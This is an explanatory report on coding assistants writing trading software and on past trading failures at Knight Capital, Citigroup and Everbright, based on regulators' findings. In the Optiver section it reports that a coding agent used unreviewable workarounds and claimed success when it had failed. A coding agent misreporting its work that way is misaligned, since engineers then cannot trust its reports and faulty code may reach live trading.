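# AI-Written Code in Live Trading Systems and the Lessons of Past Trading Failures

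## How trading code reaches an exchange and where AI writes it

Electronic trading is the buying and selling of securities by software. In the large stock and futures markets, programs choose the time, size and venue of most orders and send them to the exchange, often within microseconds (millionths of a second). Over the past few years, programmers have written a growing share of this software with coding assistants, which are language-model tools that write or edit code. A coding assistant that also runs commands and tests by itself is a coding agent. AI-written code is code that a language model produced wholly or largely, whether or not a person reviewed it.

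In 2012 the US broker Knight Capital lost about $460 million in under an hour after a small mistake in a release, the step that puts new or changed code on the machines that trade. No language model was involved. Coding assistants raise the question of whether such failures will become more common or happen at several firms at once, and whether the staff on duty will understand the code well enough to stop a faulty program.

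### One order, from customer to exchange

Suppose a pension fund sends its broker an order to buy 50,000 shares of a stock trading at about $40. The exchange keeps an order book, a list of all unfilled offers to buy and sell a security, sorted by price. Liquidity is the amount that someone can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much. Part of it comes from market makers, firms that continuously quote both a buying and a selling price and earn the difference. If the fund's whole order reached the book at once, it would use up the cheapest offers and the fund would pay more for the remaining shares, so the broker's software sends the order in gradually.

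The order management system first records the client, the security, the number of shares and any price limit. It then tracks how much of the order the broker has filled. It is mostly a ledger, and a delay of a few milliseconds here does no harm.

The algorithm then sets the schedule. A common type aims for the volume-weighted average price (VWAP), which is the day's average price with each trade weighted by its size. To match it closely, the algorithm buys more when the market is busy and less when it is quiet. In lots of 500 shares, the fund's order takes a hundred purchases, about one every four minutes over a US trading day.

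The order router carries out that schedule. It splits the full order (the parent order) into smaller child orders and picks a trading venue for each. US stocks trade on more than a dozen exchanges and a few dozen private venues, so the router compares prices and the odds that an order will fill at each, usually in well under a millisecond.

Before a child order leaves the firm, it must pass the pre-trade controls, automatic checks on details such as its size and price. These checks take a few microseconds in ordinary software and less than one on specialised chips. The exchange's computers then match the order against the book, or add it to the book to wait, and report back in well under a millisecond.

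Position monitoring adds up the reports, compares the firm's holdings with its limits and alerts staff when something looks wrong. The totals can refresh many times a second, but even a quick operator might need half a minute to read an alert and reach the kill switch, which cancels the firm's open orders and stops new ones. In that time, a program that sends an order every 100 microseconds would send 300,000 orders.

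A market maker's path is shorter, because there is no customer order to record or schedule. Its strategy program reads the market and sets its own quotes. Some firms run that loop on programmable chips, which became known for "absorbing market data and adjusting orders in real time", as Sprague writes in *FPGA Hardware at Optiver*. Optiver is a market maker based in Amsterdam.

### Where a coding assistant can enter

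A language model can write any of the several kinds of code that affect what reaches the exchange, including code that never sends an order itself.

| Code | What it does | What a defect can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Research scripts | Try a trading idea on past data | A bad strategy or a wrong parameter goes into live use |
| Strategy logic | Sets price, size and timing | Orders go out at the wrong price or size |
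| Order router | Splits orders and picks venues | Child orders go out twice, or to the wrong place |
| Risk checks | Stop orders that break a limit | Bad orders pass |
| Tests | Compare a program's behaviour with what its designers expect | A defect somewhere else stays hidden |
| Configuration | Holds the values that programs read when they start | Correct code acts on a wrong value |
| Release scripts | Copy new versions onto the live machines | Machines run different versions side by side |

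Configuration looks the least like programming and is easy to approve without careful review. In a hypothetical case, the router's settings include the line `quantity_unit = shares`. Someone asks a coding assistant to adapt the file for a new venue whose manual gives quantities in lots of 100 shares, and the assistant changes the line to `quantity_unit = lots`. The router now multiplies every quantity by 100. When the algorithm orders 500 shares, the router buys 50,000. It then divides the purchased quantity by 100 and reports 500, which matches the order, so the algorithm orders again four minutes later.

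Eight minutes in, after the third child order, the broker has bought 150,000 shares for a client who wanted 50,000. If nobody stopped the router before the close, it would buy five million shares, worth about $200 million even if the price never moved.

Nobody has changed the algorithm, and all its tests still pass. Other settings determine whether anything stops the orders. A pre-trade limit of 20,000 shares per order blocks the first one, while a limit of 100,000 lets them all through, and this limit is also a line of configuration. Position monitoring catches the error if it counts from the exchange's reports, but not if it takes its numbers from the router, which still show 500.

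### Code that AI writes and trades that AI decides

Much of the public discussion of AI in markets is about models that forecast prices or choose trades, rather than assistants that write code. The models run while the market is open, and their output changes with every new piece of data. A coding assistant has usually finished its work before trading starts. It produces ordinary program text that people can read and test, and a firm can go back to an earlier version (a rollback). The two uses can overlap, as when a coding assistant writes the script that trains a forecasting model, but evidence about one is weak evidence about the other.

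*AI in Trading* (February 2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), describes how AI models are used in trading. The FMSB is a private, industry-led body that writes standards for wholesale markets, and it based the review on discussions with its members. It found AI mostly inside small modules of larger systems, where it estimates liquidity, suggests venues or helps to predict prices. In one example, a VWAP algorithm uses AI models to forecast price and volume, but splits, schedules and executes orders with no further AI logic. The FMSB also describes AI closer to the market, such as order routers that use it to choose a venue, and notes that many of these systems were running at scale before the recent advances in AI.

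The FMSB found that generative AI techniques, which produce text and code, "are not currently understood to be deployed in direct trading applications". This finding is based on what practitioners told the board, and the review gives no count of firms. Its case study of a hypothetical currency dealer shows where a language model might fit for now. The model turns news, central bank data and analysts' reports into a signal of market mood. Because the model is slow, the dealer keeps it several steps away from any client or venue. Other programs turn the signal into prices, and the resulting trades still have to pass limits on position, size and price.

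Traders' opinions had not changed much by November, when St. Clair (2026) reported in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts* that they expected the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them employed for a while.

The FMSB is fairly relaxed about present uses of AI, mainly because independent limits outside the model cap the damage, however odd its output. It accepts that this would change if firms embedded AI in the control layer, and reports that nobody in wholesale markets currently does so. AI-written code makes that reassurance harder to rely on. If a programmer uses a coding assistant to rewrite a limit check, the firm could still truthfully tell the FMSB that its controls contain no AI. Yet if the same assistant also wrote the strategy, the same misunderstanding about units or signs could affect both. The FMSB did not look at who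 or what writes the code, so its findings don't show how likely that is.

### What firms have disclosed

Firms have disclosed much about the tools their programmers use but very little about which live programs those tools produced. *Safeguarding Operational Resilience in the Era of AI-assisted Coding* (Bulda and Degtiarenko, 2026) cites a Cambridge study of regulators, financial firms and AI vendors that ranks software engineering as the industry's most mature use of AI. Bulda and Degtiarenko work for a company that sells software testing, so they have a commercial interest in the subject, but the ranking fits what individual firms report.

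Among banks, Goldman Sachs has said the most publicly about using AI to write code. In American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding*, its chief information officer, Marco Argenti, said that a developer sets the specification and intended outcome, an agent writes and tests the code, and people review it. In American Banker's *#3 Marco Argenti gives Goldman Sachs coders an AI helper*, he put the efficiency gain at up to 20%. That is lower than some claims for these tools, and perhaps more believable for a bank that had 12,000 engineers, by his count in *From Where I Sit*.

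A model at Goldman can write source code but cannot by itself produce the signed program that the bank's machines will run, according to Rosa Del Mar's (2026) summary of an interview with Argenti on Bloomberg's *Odd Lots* podcast. In November, the bank restricted AI coding tools to developers and "strats", its quantitative analysts, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *The most impressive 30-year-old hedge fund manager in New York* (Butcher, 2026). Traders and bankers had been making their own tools, including some that monitored client trading flows.

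Hedge funds and trading firms describe a similar mix of enthusiasm and caution. Citadel, a hedge fund whose engineers build both trading infrastructure and research tools, says it introduces AI tools gradually and with guardrails, and that engineers still need to understand the systems they run. At Balyasny, another hedge fund, the head of quantitative research used OpenAI's models for research that is far removed from sending orders. The topic was crowding, the danger that many funds hold the same positions and all try to sell at once. *The wittiest quant describes how AI is changing his job* (Davies, 2026) reports that the result was a 35-page study.

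Jane Street, a trading firm that writes most of its software in the programming language OCaml, found that conventional developer tools suited it poorly. *Building AI-Powered Developer Tools at Jane Street* (Crepezzi, 2025) describes how the firm built its own AI assistance instead. Writing for Jane Street in June 2026, Yaron Minsky saw "a big gap" between the code that models generate and code fit to release, and complained of needless complexity and strange bugs. Staff therefore spend a lot of time checking what the agents produce. The firm is now hiring a team for formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification. For 25 years it had thought them not worthwhile for most software. In a 2026 talk summarised in Antithesis' *Now more than ever* (2026), Minsky argued that AI should add to programmers' understanding and not replace it.

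Optiver's *Engineering the Agentic SDLC* (software development life cycle) is the account that comes closest to a live order path. For each exchange it joins, Optiver needs a component that logs in, exchanges regular "heartbeat" messages to show the connection is alive, and communicates with the rest of the firm's systems. Building these components is repetitive, but mishandling small differences between exchanges can be costly. Optiver set out to have an agent do most of the work.

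A generic coding agent got about halfway through the job. It could not reliably run the firm's test tools or recognize errors in its own code, and it filled the gaps with workarounds that the engineers thought should never have passed review. It also reported success when it had failed. The engineers therefore stopped relying on the agent to judge its own work. They divided the job into phases with an automatic check between them, built tests from recorded exchange traffic, and ran whole scenarios in a non-production environment that gave a plain pass or fail. They also rewrote parts of the component to remove silent defaults, which are values a program assumes when nobody has set them.

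Optiver reports 85% less engineering effort, a 75% shorter time to market, and output that was about 90% ready for review. It chose the task because the constraints were already well understood, and it does not explain how it measured these figures. Code that is ready for review still needs more work before it can trade, and Optiver does not say whether the agent's code now handles live orders.

Agents may also be close to handling configuration and releases. In Optiver's *Platform engineering, end to end*, Pat Cooney, the firm's head of platform engineering, describes bots that talk to staff and make "changes in the environment", but does not say whether that includes the machines that trade. John Feminella of the hedge fund Two Sigma, speaking in a personal capacity, argued at a New York conference in October that an agent that deploys production software needs different scrutiny from one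 that summarises support tickets.

Suppliers differ in how they use AI-written code. Trumid, which runs an electronic market for corporate bonds, expected to make nearly four times as many software releases in a year as it did in 2024, and credits its AI-driven process in *The Product is Our Language*. *We Don't Use AI-Generated Code in Live Production Environments* (Droussiotis, 2026) describes the opposite approach at Spotware, which sells trading platforms to brokers.

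All of this comes from firms with a reason to talk about their technology. Optiver concedes that outside engineers "rarely get an inside look" at how trading firms build technology. Robinson (2026), in *Citadel Securities, Two Sigma and Bridgewater Detail AI Use Cases*, attributes the new openness largely to recruitment, since trading firms and AI laboratories compete for the same mathematicians and engineers. Statements made to attract recruits are unlikely to describe failures. Robinson has also collected 79 public statements from more than 40 financial companies. The uses he picked out from the October conference, which he reported on, were things like spotting internal projects that were likely to run into trouble.

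None of the firms here says how much of its live order-path code a model wrote, or identifies a router or risk check in daily use as AI-written. Models probably wrote some of this code. Optiver applied its agent to a component that every exchange connection needs, and Jane Street probably wouldn't spend so much time checking agents' code if it planned to release none of it.

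## Knight Capital, August 2012: one missed server and a $460 million loss

Trading firms rarely describe how their live code fails, so outsiders mostly depend on regulators for the details. One of the fullest accounts is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled its case against Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker and market maker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

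Knight paid retail brokers to send it their customers' orders. On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) launched its Retail Liquidity Program, hoping to win back some of that business (Fortune, 2012). Knight wanted its customers to be able to use the programme from the first morning, so it had to change its order router, SMARS, which accounted for at least 1% of trading in US-listed shares.

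### Nine years of unused code

SMARS contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left in the code. An order could still start it if a particular yes-or-no marker, called a flag, was set to "yes".

When Power Peg was in use, a counter added up the shares traded by its child orders, and Power Peg stopped sending them once the total reached the size of the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code so that it could use the counting in another application. It did not retest Power Peg afterwards. The move had made Power Peg defective, but the defect did no harm for seven years.

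In 2012 Knight's programmers reused the old flag for the new retail programme. They planned to replace Power Peg with the new code, so that "yes" would mean the retail programme. This works if every machine has the new code before the first flagged order arrives. On a machine that still has the old code, the same flag starts Power Peg.

Knight began the release on 27 July, copying the new code to a few servers at a time on successive days. Firms often release in stages to limit the damage if the new code is bad. SMARS ran on eight servers. A technician did not copy the code to one of them, and nobody noticed. Knight had no written release procedure for SMARS, although other groups at the firm had written procedures, and it did not require a second technician to check the work.

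At least one later retelling, *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), blames a release script that failed silently when its connection to the server dropped. The SEC found only that a technician did not copy the code to the server, and mentioned no script. This matters for AI-written code because a coding assistant could have written such a script but could not have caused a person to skip a server.

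### Why the loop never stopped

The SEC did not publish Knight's source code, but it described the logic closely enough for a simplified version. Before 2005, Power Peg worked roughly like this:

```
filled = 0
while filled < parent_quantity:
    send a child order
    filled = filled + shares_traded
```

If a parent order is for 500 shares and each child order is for 100, `filled` rises by 100 after each trade. After the fifth trade it equals 500, the condition on the second line becomes false, and the loop ends.

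Moving the counter had the same effect as deleting the last line:

```
filled = 0
while filled < parent_quantity:
    send a child order
```

Now `filled` stays at zero however many shares trade. It is always less than 500, so the router keeps sending child orders until somebody stops it. Another part of Knight's order handling recorded that the parent orders were full, but Knight had built nothing to pass this information to SMARS.

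On the morning of 1 August, the eight servers therefore treated the same order in two ways:

```
seven servers:   if flag is yes, use the retail programme
eighth server:   if flag is yes, run Power Peg
```

A reviewer who read only the new code would probably have found nothing wrong with it, and it worked on the seven servers that had it. The fault arose when a flag from 2012 reached a loop that someone had broken in 2005, a combination that no programmer had deliberately written.

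### What 212 orders did to the market

The eighth server started sending child orders when the market opened at 9:30. The defective code processed 212 small parent orders from retail customers. In about 45 minutes it produced over 4 million completed trades in 154 stocks, totaling more than 397 million shares. On average, each parent order led to some 19,000 trades totaling almost 1.9 million shares.

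By the time Knight stopped the router, it had bought about $3.5 billion more than it had sold in 80 of the stocks. It was short by about $3.15 billion in the other 74, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy back.

Knight's orders were large enough to move prices. In 75 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than a fifth of the trading, and the price moved by more than 5%. In 37 of those, it accounted for more than half of the trading, and the price moved by more than 10%. Some small companies' shares moved much further. Wizzard Software rose above $14 after closing at $3.50 the night before, according to *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Wagner, 2012).

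The NYSE found irregular trading in 148 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms’ shares* (2012). In those six, it cancelled only trades at least 30% away from the opening price. Knight had to close its remaining positions at market prices. *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (Popper, 2012) reported that Knight's own buying had pushed up the price of many of the shares, and that it appears to have lost most of the money when it resold them for less. The loss was about 7% of the value of the unwanted positions, or around $10 million for every minute the router ran.

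Published figures for the loss differ because they count different things. Knight first estimated it at $440 million. Its third-quarter results put the trading loss at $457.6 million and the total with related costs at $461.1 million, which fits the SEC's "more than $460 million". Wagner attributed the quarterly loss of $764.3 million to the software, but nearly half of that was an accounting entry. Knight had raised emergency money by selling investors preferred shares that they could convert into ordinary shares below the market price, and accounting rules treat the discount as a dividend.

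Knight's share price fell by 32% on the day of the failure and by 63% the next day. The firm told investors that there had been "substantial doubt" about its ability to continue, according to the filing in Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012). Five days after the failure, it raised $400 million from investors who could take about 73% of its ordinary shares in return. Less than a year later, Knight merged with the trading firm GETCO.

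### Warnings and limits that stopped nothing

Knight had a warning an hour and a half before the market opened. At about 8:01, SMARS began processing customers' orders for pre-market trading, and an internal system began sending automatic e-mails that mentioned SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them to a group of staff before the 9:30 open. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them as they came in. Nobody used them to diagnose the problem after the open either.

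Most of Knight's controls on bad orders sat in front of its router, SMARS, in the customer interface, the order management system and the system that filled customers' orders internally. The 212 parent orders were valid, so those controls let them through. The fault occurred after that point, and Knight had no adequate check on the orders leaving SMARS. For example, it did not compare them with the orders coming in. Knight also had a cap that kept limit prices within 9.5% of the best price in the market, but it did not apply to these orders because they had arrived before the open for the opening auction.

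The surplus trades ended up in the 33 Account, an internal account where Knight temporarily held trades that its systems could not match to an unfilled parent order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any control that could block orders, so it did not stop the unwanted positions from reaching more than 3,000 times that amount. One of Knight's trading groups had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies that lost too much money, but the firm had not applied this safeguard to the router.

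Almost as soon as the market opened, senior staff noticed a large volume of positions building up in the 33 Account on PMON, Knight's main risk-monitoring screen. But PMON only showed positions after the trades had happened and could not block an order. It gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so anyone watching had to know them already. It also fell behind when volumes were high, so some of its reports that morning were wrong. Because the 33 Account held trades from several sources, staff could not quickly identify the source of the new ones.

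### The rollback

Knight had no written guidance for an incident like this. Its technology staff looked for the fault while SMARS was still connected to the market and sending orders. At some point they uninstalled the new retail code from the seven servers where it worked.

The rollback restored the old version of the router, including Power Peg, on those seven machines. Customers' orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes", so servers that had handled them correctly began to run the endless loop too. The SEC found that the rollback made the problem worse, but does not say when it happened or estimate how much of the loss followed from it.

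The decision to go back to the old version is understandable. In *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (Kitchen Soap, 2013), John Allspaw, an engineer who had worked in web operations, asks whether anyone should be surprised that a team with a problem right after a release would return to the last version known to work. That is usually the right thing to do, but Knight's old version had been safe only because no order carried the flag, and by 1 August orders did. To go back safely, Knight would have had to change the orders as well as the code.

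Knight made the same assumption in its first public explanation, a filing reprinted by Mondo Visione that attributed the losses to trading software the firm had installed that day and since removed. The SEC later found that the release had started five days earlier and that the new software had worked wherever Knight installed it; the losses began on the one server without it.

### The test-data loss and the SEC's verdict

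Knight had already had a similar, smaller accident. In October 2011 it used test data for a weekend disaster recovery exercise. When trading began on Monday morning, one of its market-making desks was still using the test data to generate live quotes, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million.

Knight responded sensibly by limiting that system to market hours, making it stop quoting after a trade, and adding a check of the test data to a disaster-recovery checklist. But it did not consider more broadly how to stop bad orders from any other system, whatever the cause. The SEC concluded that Knight "reacted to the events narrowly" and tried only to prevent the exact same problem from happening again. A limit on orders leaving the firm, regardless of which program sent them, would have helped in both October 2011 and August 2012.

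The firm's formal reviews had the same weakness. The Market Access Rule, which requires brokers to run risk controls on orders they send to the market, took effect in 2011. Knight's compliance department responded mostly by listing the existing controls and confirming that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. Later reviews did not cover the release of code or old code left on servers. In March 2012 the chief executive signed the annual certificate. Because of a drafting error, it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. He had not noticed the error and believed that the firm complied.

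Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first enforcement of the market access rule, according to an SEC press release (2013). The SEC also censured the firm and ordered it to hire an independent consultant to review its software development, releases, order routers, capital limits and incident response. Some of the findings concerned short sales that Knight had marked incorrectly. The penalty was small next to a loss that had nearly destroyed the company, so the case probably mattered more as a guide for other brokers to how the SEC read the rule. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* noted for the law firm's clients that the charges covered failures to retest old code and to have a second technician check a release, as well as missing limits on orders, which meant that a broker could now break the rule through careless releases.

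### Which single measures could have been enough

The SEC named three measures that could each have prevented the failure or exposed the fault in time:

- a retest of Power Peg in 2005, which could have shown that moving the counter had disabled it
- a written procedure for double-checking the release in July 2012, which could have revealed the missed server
- a procedure that fed the 97 e-mails into Knight's monitoring, which could have led staff to the fault before the open

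The double-check looks the strongest of the three, because someone comparing the eight servers would have needed no special knowledge to see that one was different.

The e-mails are a weaker case. To act on them, staff would have had to know what Power Peg was, nine years after Knight stopped using it. Allspaw asks in Kitchen Soap whether the system had sent such messages before and whether the recipients trusted them. Neither question can be settled from the SEC's findings. He also argues that the SEC's order lists broken rules but cannot explain the accident, because stating what people should have done doesn't show why their choices made sense to them at the time. For instance, it is not known why the technician believed all eight servers had the new code.

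One commenter on his post objected that hindsight was irrelevant, because well before the accident the SEC had already required risk limits at the point where orders leave the firm. Hindsight does make the 97 e-mails look more telling than they would have on the day, but nobody needed to foresee the Power Peg fault to see that a router should have a limit. The SEC attributed the size of the loss to the missing limits and the missing guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Both safeguards would have worked without anyone knowing the cause of the fault.

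### Which links depended on who wrote the code

Programmers made three of the decisions that led to the loss when they left Power Peg in the router, moved its counter, and reused its flag. A coding assistant might have done better on the first, because deleting old code is tedious and people put it off. *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chandratre and Datar, 2026) mentions the 2012 loss as a reason to do this work and reports a test of agents that remove old flags and the code behind them at the delivery company DoorDash. Engineers accepted 45 of 50 removals, 14 of them after a revision, at an average cost of $4.79. In the five failures, the agent missed one or two links in a long chain of calls. Power Peg might have been one of the harder cases, because another application had started using part of its code.

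The moved counter is the most worrying link, because an ordinary edit broke something its author was not working on. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents make series of three changes to real Python projects. Two-thirds of the versions that agents inherited from their own earlier work already failed earlier tests, and only 1.9% of the tasks that started from those failing versions ended with every test passing. When the inherited code passed all earlier tests, agents did as well as they did on human developers' code.

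The two-thirds figure overstates how often agents break working code, because it includes features that they never got right. Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin (2026) counted the two kinds of failure separately in *Everything but the Software*. They had agents add ten features to a small Python package, and only one run in 315 ended with something broken that had worked before. Both experiments used code far simpler than a trading firm's, and both relied on tests of the old behaviour. Knight did not retest Power Peg in 2005, so an agent told to keep all the tests passing could have moved the counter, passed every test that Knight ran, and left the same defect.

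Reusing the flag was risky no matter who wrote the code, and agents may be prone to a related mistake. *When Relevant Code Is Wrong* (Assunção and Periyathambi, 2026) argues that the code an agent retrieves as most relevant to its task may be disabled by a flag. The study tested code retrieval, not the changes agents then made, so it is unclear how often this leads to a defect.

The rest of the chain would have been the same whether a person or an AI wrote the code. A person missed the server, staff did not read the e-mails, and Knight had not connected the $2 million limit to anything. Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin cite Knight to show that checks on a new feature can all pass while the machines it runs on still hold an old fault. AI could still make a missed server more likely by increasing the number of releases. The bond-trading company Trumid expected to release nearly four times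 as often, and a firm that did so while still copying code by hand would have nearly four times as many chances to skip a machine.

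## Errors at Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Everbright and others: controls that did not stop the orders

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business who meant to sell $58 million of European shares entered an order to sell $444 billion. Unlike Knight Capital, which had no working limit on the orders that left its router, Citigroup had several limits, and its controls blocked or suspended orders worth $418 billion. The bank still sold $1.4 billion of shares in just under 14 minutes, about 24 times what the trader intended, while share prices fell across Europe.

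Two UK regulators fined the firm and published their findings. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the soundness of banks. Most of what follows comes from the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024).

### How $58 million became $444 billion

The trader worked on the Delta 1 desk, which sells products that track the price of shares or share indices one for one. The desk hedges these trades by buying or selling the underlying shares to cancel its own risk. That morning it received a request to sell 24,800 futures contracts on the MSCI World, a worldwide share index. To hedge part of the European portion, the trader wanted to sell shares worth $58 million.

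The spreadsheet tool that the desk could use to build such baskets of shares was down, so the trader typed the order straight into the order management system. The form had one box for a dollar value and another for a number of index units, and the trader put 58 million in the units box. At more than $7,600 a unit, the system built a $444 billion basket of sell orders in 349 stocks.

The trader checked the size. One field on the screen showed the value of the order, calculated as the number of units times the index price. The price came from an outside data feed that was also down, so the system used a default price of −1 and the field showed −58,000,000. The trader was expecting 58 million, and a minus sign may not look odd on a sale. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total, but the trader did not look at them.

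Programmers often use −1 to mark a missing number, and here the next calculation used it as a real price. Optiver's engineers removed the same kind of silent default from their exchange component. A reviewer could easily miss such a default because the code gives the right answer whenever the feed is running.

### 711 warnings in one box

At 08:56 the system showed the trader a single pop-up with 711 warnings. Of these, 65 were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and the rest were soft blocks, which a trader can dismiss. The pop-up displayed 18 lines at a time, so reading them all would have taken 40 screens, but the trader could respond without scrolling. The trader could cancel the whole basket or override the soft blocks, and chose to override them.

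The potentially most useful warning was at the bottom of the list. The desk had a $100 million soft block on the total value of a basket, and this basket was more than 4,000 times larger. But the check relied on the missing market data, so the message read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". ("Wave notional" is the bank's term for the total value of a basket.) The missing data had undermined both the trader's own check and the warning meant to back it up, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

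Alert overload occurs when people receive so many warnings that they stop reading them. Citigroup had signs of it well before 2022. During a smaller incident in November 2020, a trader on the Delta 1 desk closed a similar pop-up and later explained that traders saw it frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. Three months earlier, the bank's internal auditors had found that nobody was checking whether traders' overrides of soft blocks were appropriate.

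The number of warnings does not fully explain the error. After the override, the system showed a short confirmation box with the number of remaining orders, 291, and their total value, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The FCA faulted the bank for letting traders dismiss the long list of warnings without scrolling through it, but the trader's response to the short box suggests that a better-designed list might not have prevented the error.

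The hard blocks automatically stopped any single stock order above $2 billion or 200 million shares, which removed 58 orders worth $248 billion. Because the mistake was spread over 349 stocks, the other 291 orders averaged about $670 million each, far below the $2 billion limit, so the limit on each stock did not stop them.

Either of two further hard blocks would have cancelled every order:

- A cap on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since May 2013, and by 2022 it stood at $4 billion, but the bank had never extended it to Europe.
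- A cap on each order as a share of the stock's average daily trading. Citigroup applied one, at 95%, to orders that went directly to the market, but not to orders that went through its algorithms.

Citigroup added both to the London desk's system by 13 May 2022, eleven days after the error, and cut the limit for a single stock from $2 billion to $250 million.

### Why the regulators give two figures

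In its summary of the case, the FCA (2024) says that $189 billion of the basket went to a trading algorithm. The PRA gives $196 billion. The two figures refer to different points on the same path. Orders worth $196 billion left the order management system for CitiSmart, the bank's electronic trading system. CitiSmart refused seven of them, worth $7 billion, because data were missing or markets were closed for the holiday. The remaining $189 billion went into a VWAP algorithm inside CitiSmart. The FCA's notice sets out the whole sequence:

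| Step | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader's basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped | 58 | $248 billion |
| CitiSmart received | 291 | $196 billion |
| CitiSmart refused | 7 | $7 billion |
| The VWAP algorithm received | 284 | $189 billion |
| CitiSmart suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

### Fourteen minutes of selling

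The VWAP algorithm spread the sales over the rest of the day, as designed. This gave the bank time to notice the mistake before most of the orders reached an exchange, although nobody had chosen the algorithm as a safety measure.

Once trading began, four controls in CitiSmart suspended orders that behaved abnormally, for example by generating messages too quickly. One suspended the order for a stock once its price had moved 15% since the order began. Citigroup had raised this threshold from 5% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and did not review it again until after the error. This control suspended only eight orders. The FCA concluded that a 5% threshold would have suspended more and reduced the amount sold.

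Between January 2020 and February 2021, equity derivatives traders at the bank also made about 985 changes to the maximum size in a quoting system without the approval that bank policy required. They did not know they needed it. Only 31 of the changes raised the limit, but staff could easily alter a control meant to restrain them.

Staff were also supposed to monitor the orders. As the orders entered CitiSmart, it raised 284 alerts in six seconds, one for each order above $25 million. The team that normally handled these alerts was on leave, and eight minutes earlier it had handed over to a desk that mostly looked after outside clients. That desk did not pass the alerts on. When prices fell, clients were asking its staff for the cause. The staff phoned the firm's trading desks and searched newswires for it, even though the alerts in their own monitoring system linked the orders to a single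 desk and trader.

Another team ran an independent monitor, whose filter removed 226 of the 234 suspension alerts. The team e-mailed about the incident at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the selling had stopped. Nobody replied, and the team followed up four hours later.

The trader found the error by chance at 09:07, when they opened a risk screen to check that a junior colleague had booked the client's trade. They expected the desk to be long by $1.075 billion, meaning it would gain if shares rose. Instead it was short by $800 million, and the short position was growing quickly. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the orders at 09:10:30, about 15 minutes after entering them.

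By then, Citigroup had sold shares on exchanges in 13 countries, including Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. An index covering Europe without the UK fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. The drop lasted a few minutes. The regulators say only that it "coincided" with the selling, and other firms' automated orders may have deepened it. The FCA's chart of the morning includes the main Danish and Swedish indices alongside those of France, Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland.

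Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million, each after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA's fine covers failings from April 2018 to May 2022, during which the PRA repeatedly told the firm that its trading controls were too weak.

### Two Citigroup faults that began in code

The PRA also describes smaller incidents that started with programmers, which are more relevant to AI-written code than the typing error. In the November 2020 incident, a release had changed the order management system so that clients' price limits would carry over to the child orders, but the change also applied by mistake to baskets that the bank traded for itself. Nobody had told the trading desk about the change, and the trader noticed only because the orders were taking so long to fill. The loss was minor.

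The other incident began in January 2021, when the business asked programmers to switch off some checks in the order router because CitiSmart was already doing them. Because of a bug, the change also disabled the router's volume and price checks and its protection against duplicate child orders.

The defect went unnoticed until May, when the router began sending about 600 orders a second for one client's trade in a single stock. The exchange noticed the orders at 14:27, and Citigroup's technology staff stopped the router by 14:45, after it had generated 1,066,493 child orders. The bank's own monitoring raised no alarm because the bug had disabled the control that would have triggered it.

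Like Knight's relocation of a counter in 2005, this change was a reasonable cleanup that broke another part of the system. A firm could easily give such a job to a coding assistant, and the instruction would look harmless. An outside reviewer whom the PRA required Citigroup to appoint found that the bank tested its systems one at a time and never tested an order's path through several of them. Tests of individual systems could have passed here, since CitiSmart's checks still worked and the router had dropped the checks the business wanted removed.

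### Everbright and Goldman Sachs, August 2013

Nine years before Citigroup's error, two large brokers sent large numbers of unintended orders within four days of each other. Everbright's orders were wrong in quantity and Goldman's were wrong in price, a difference that greatly affected what happened to the trades.

On 16 August 2013, software at Everbright Securities, a state-controlled Chinese broker, placed orders to buy 23.4 billion yuan of shares. The software was an arbitrage system, which trades on small price differences between related securities. It bought 7.27 billion yuan's worth (about $1.2 billion), according to China Daily's *Regulator sets final penalties for trading error by Everbright* (2013). The main Shanghai index rose by 5.96% in about two minutes. WatersTechnology's *CSRC Widens Everbright Glitch Probe* quotes a spokesperson for China's securities regulator, who blamed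 "program call errors and quota control failure". In other words, the program had a defect and the limit that should have contained it did not work. The regulator also looked into whether the system's outside supplier was at fault.

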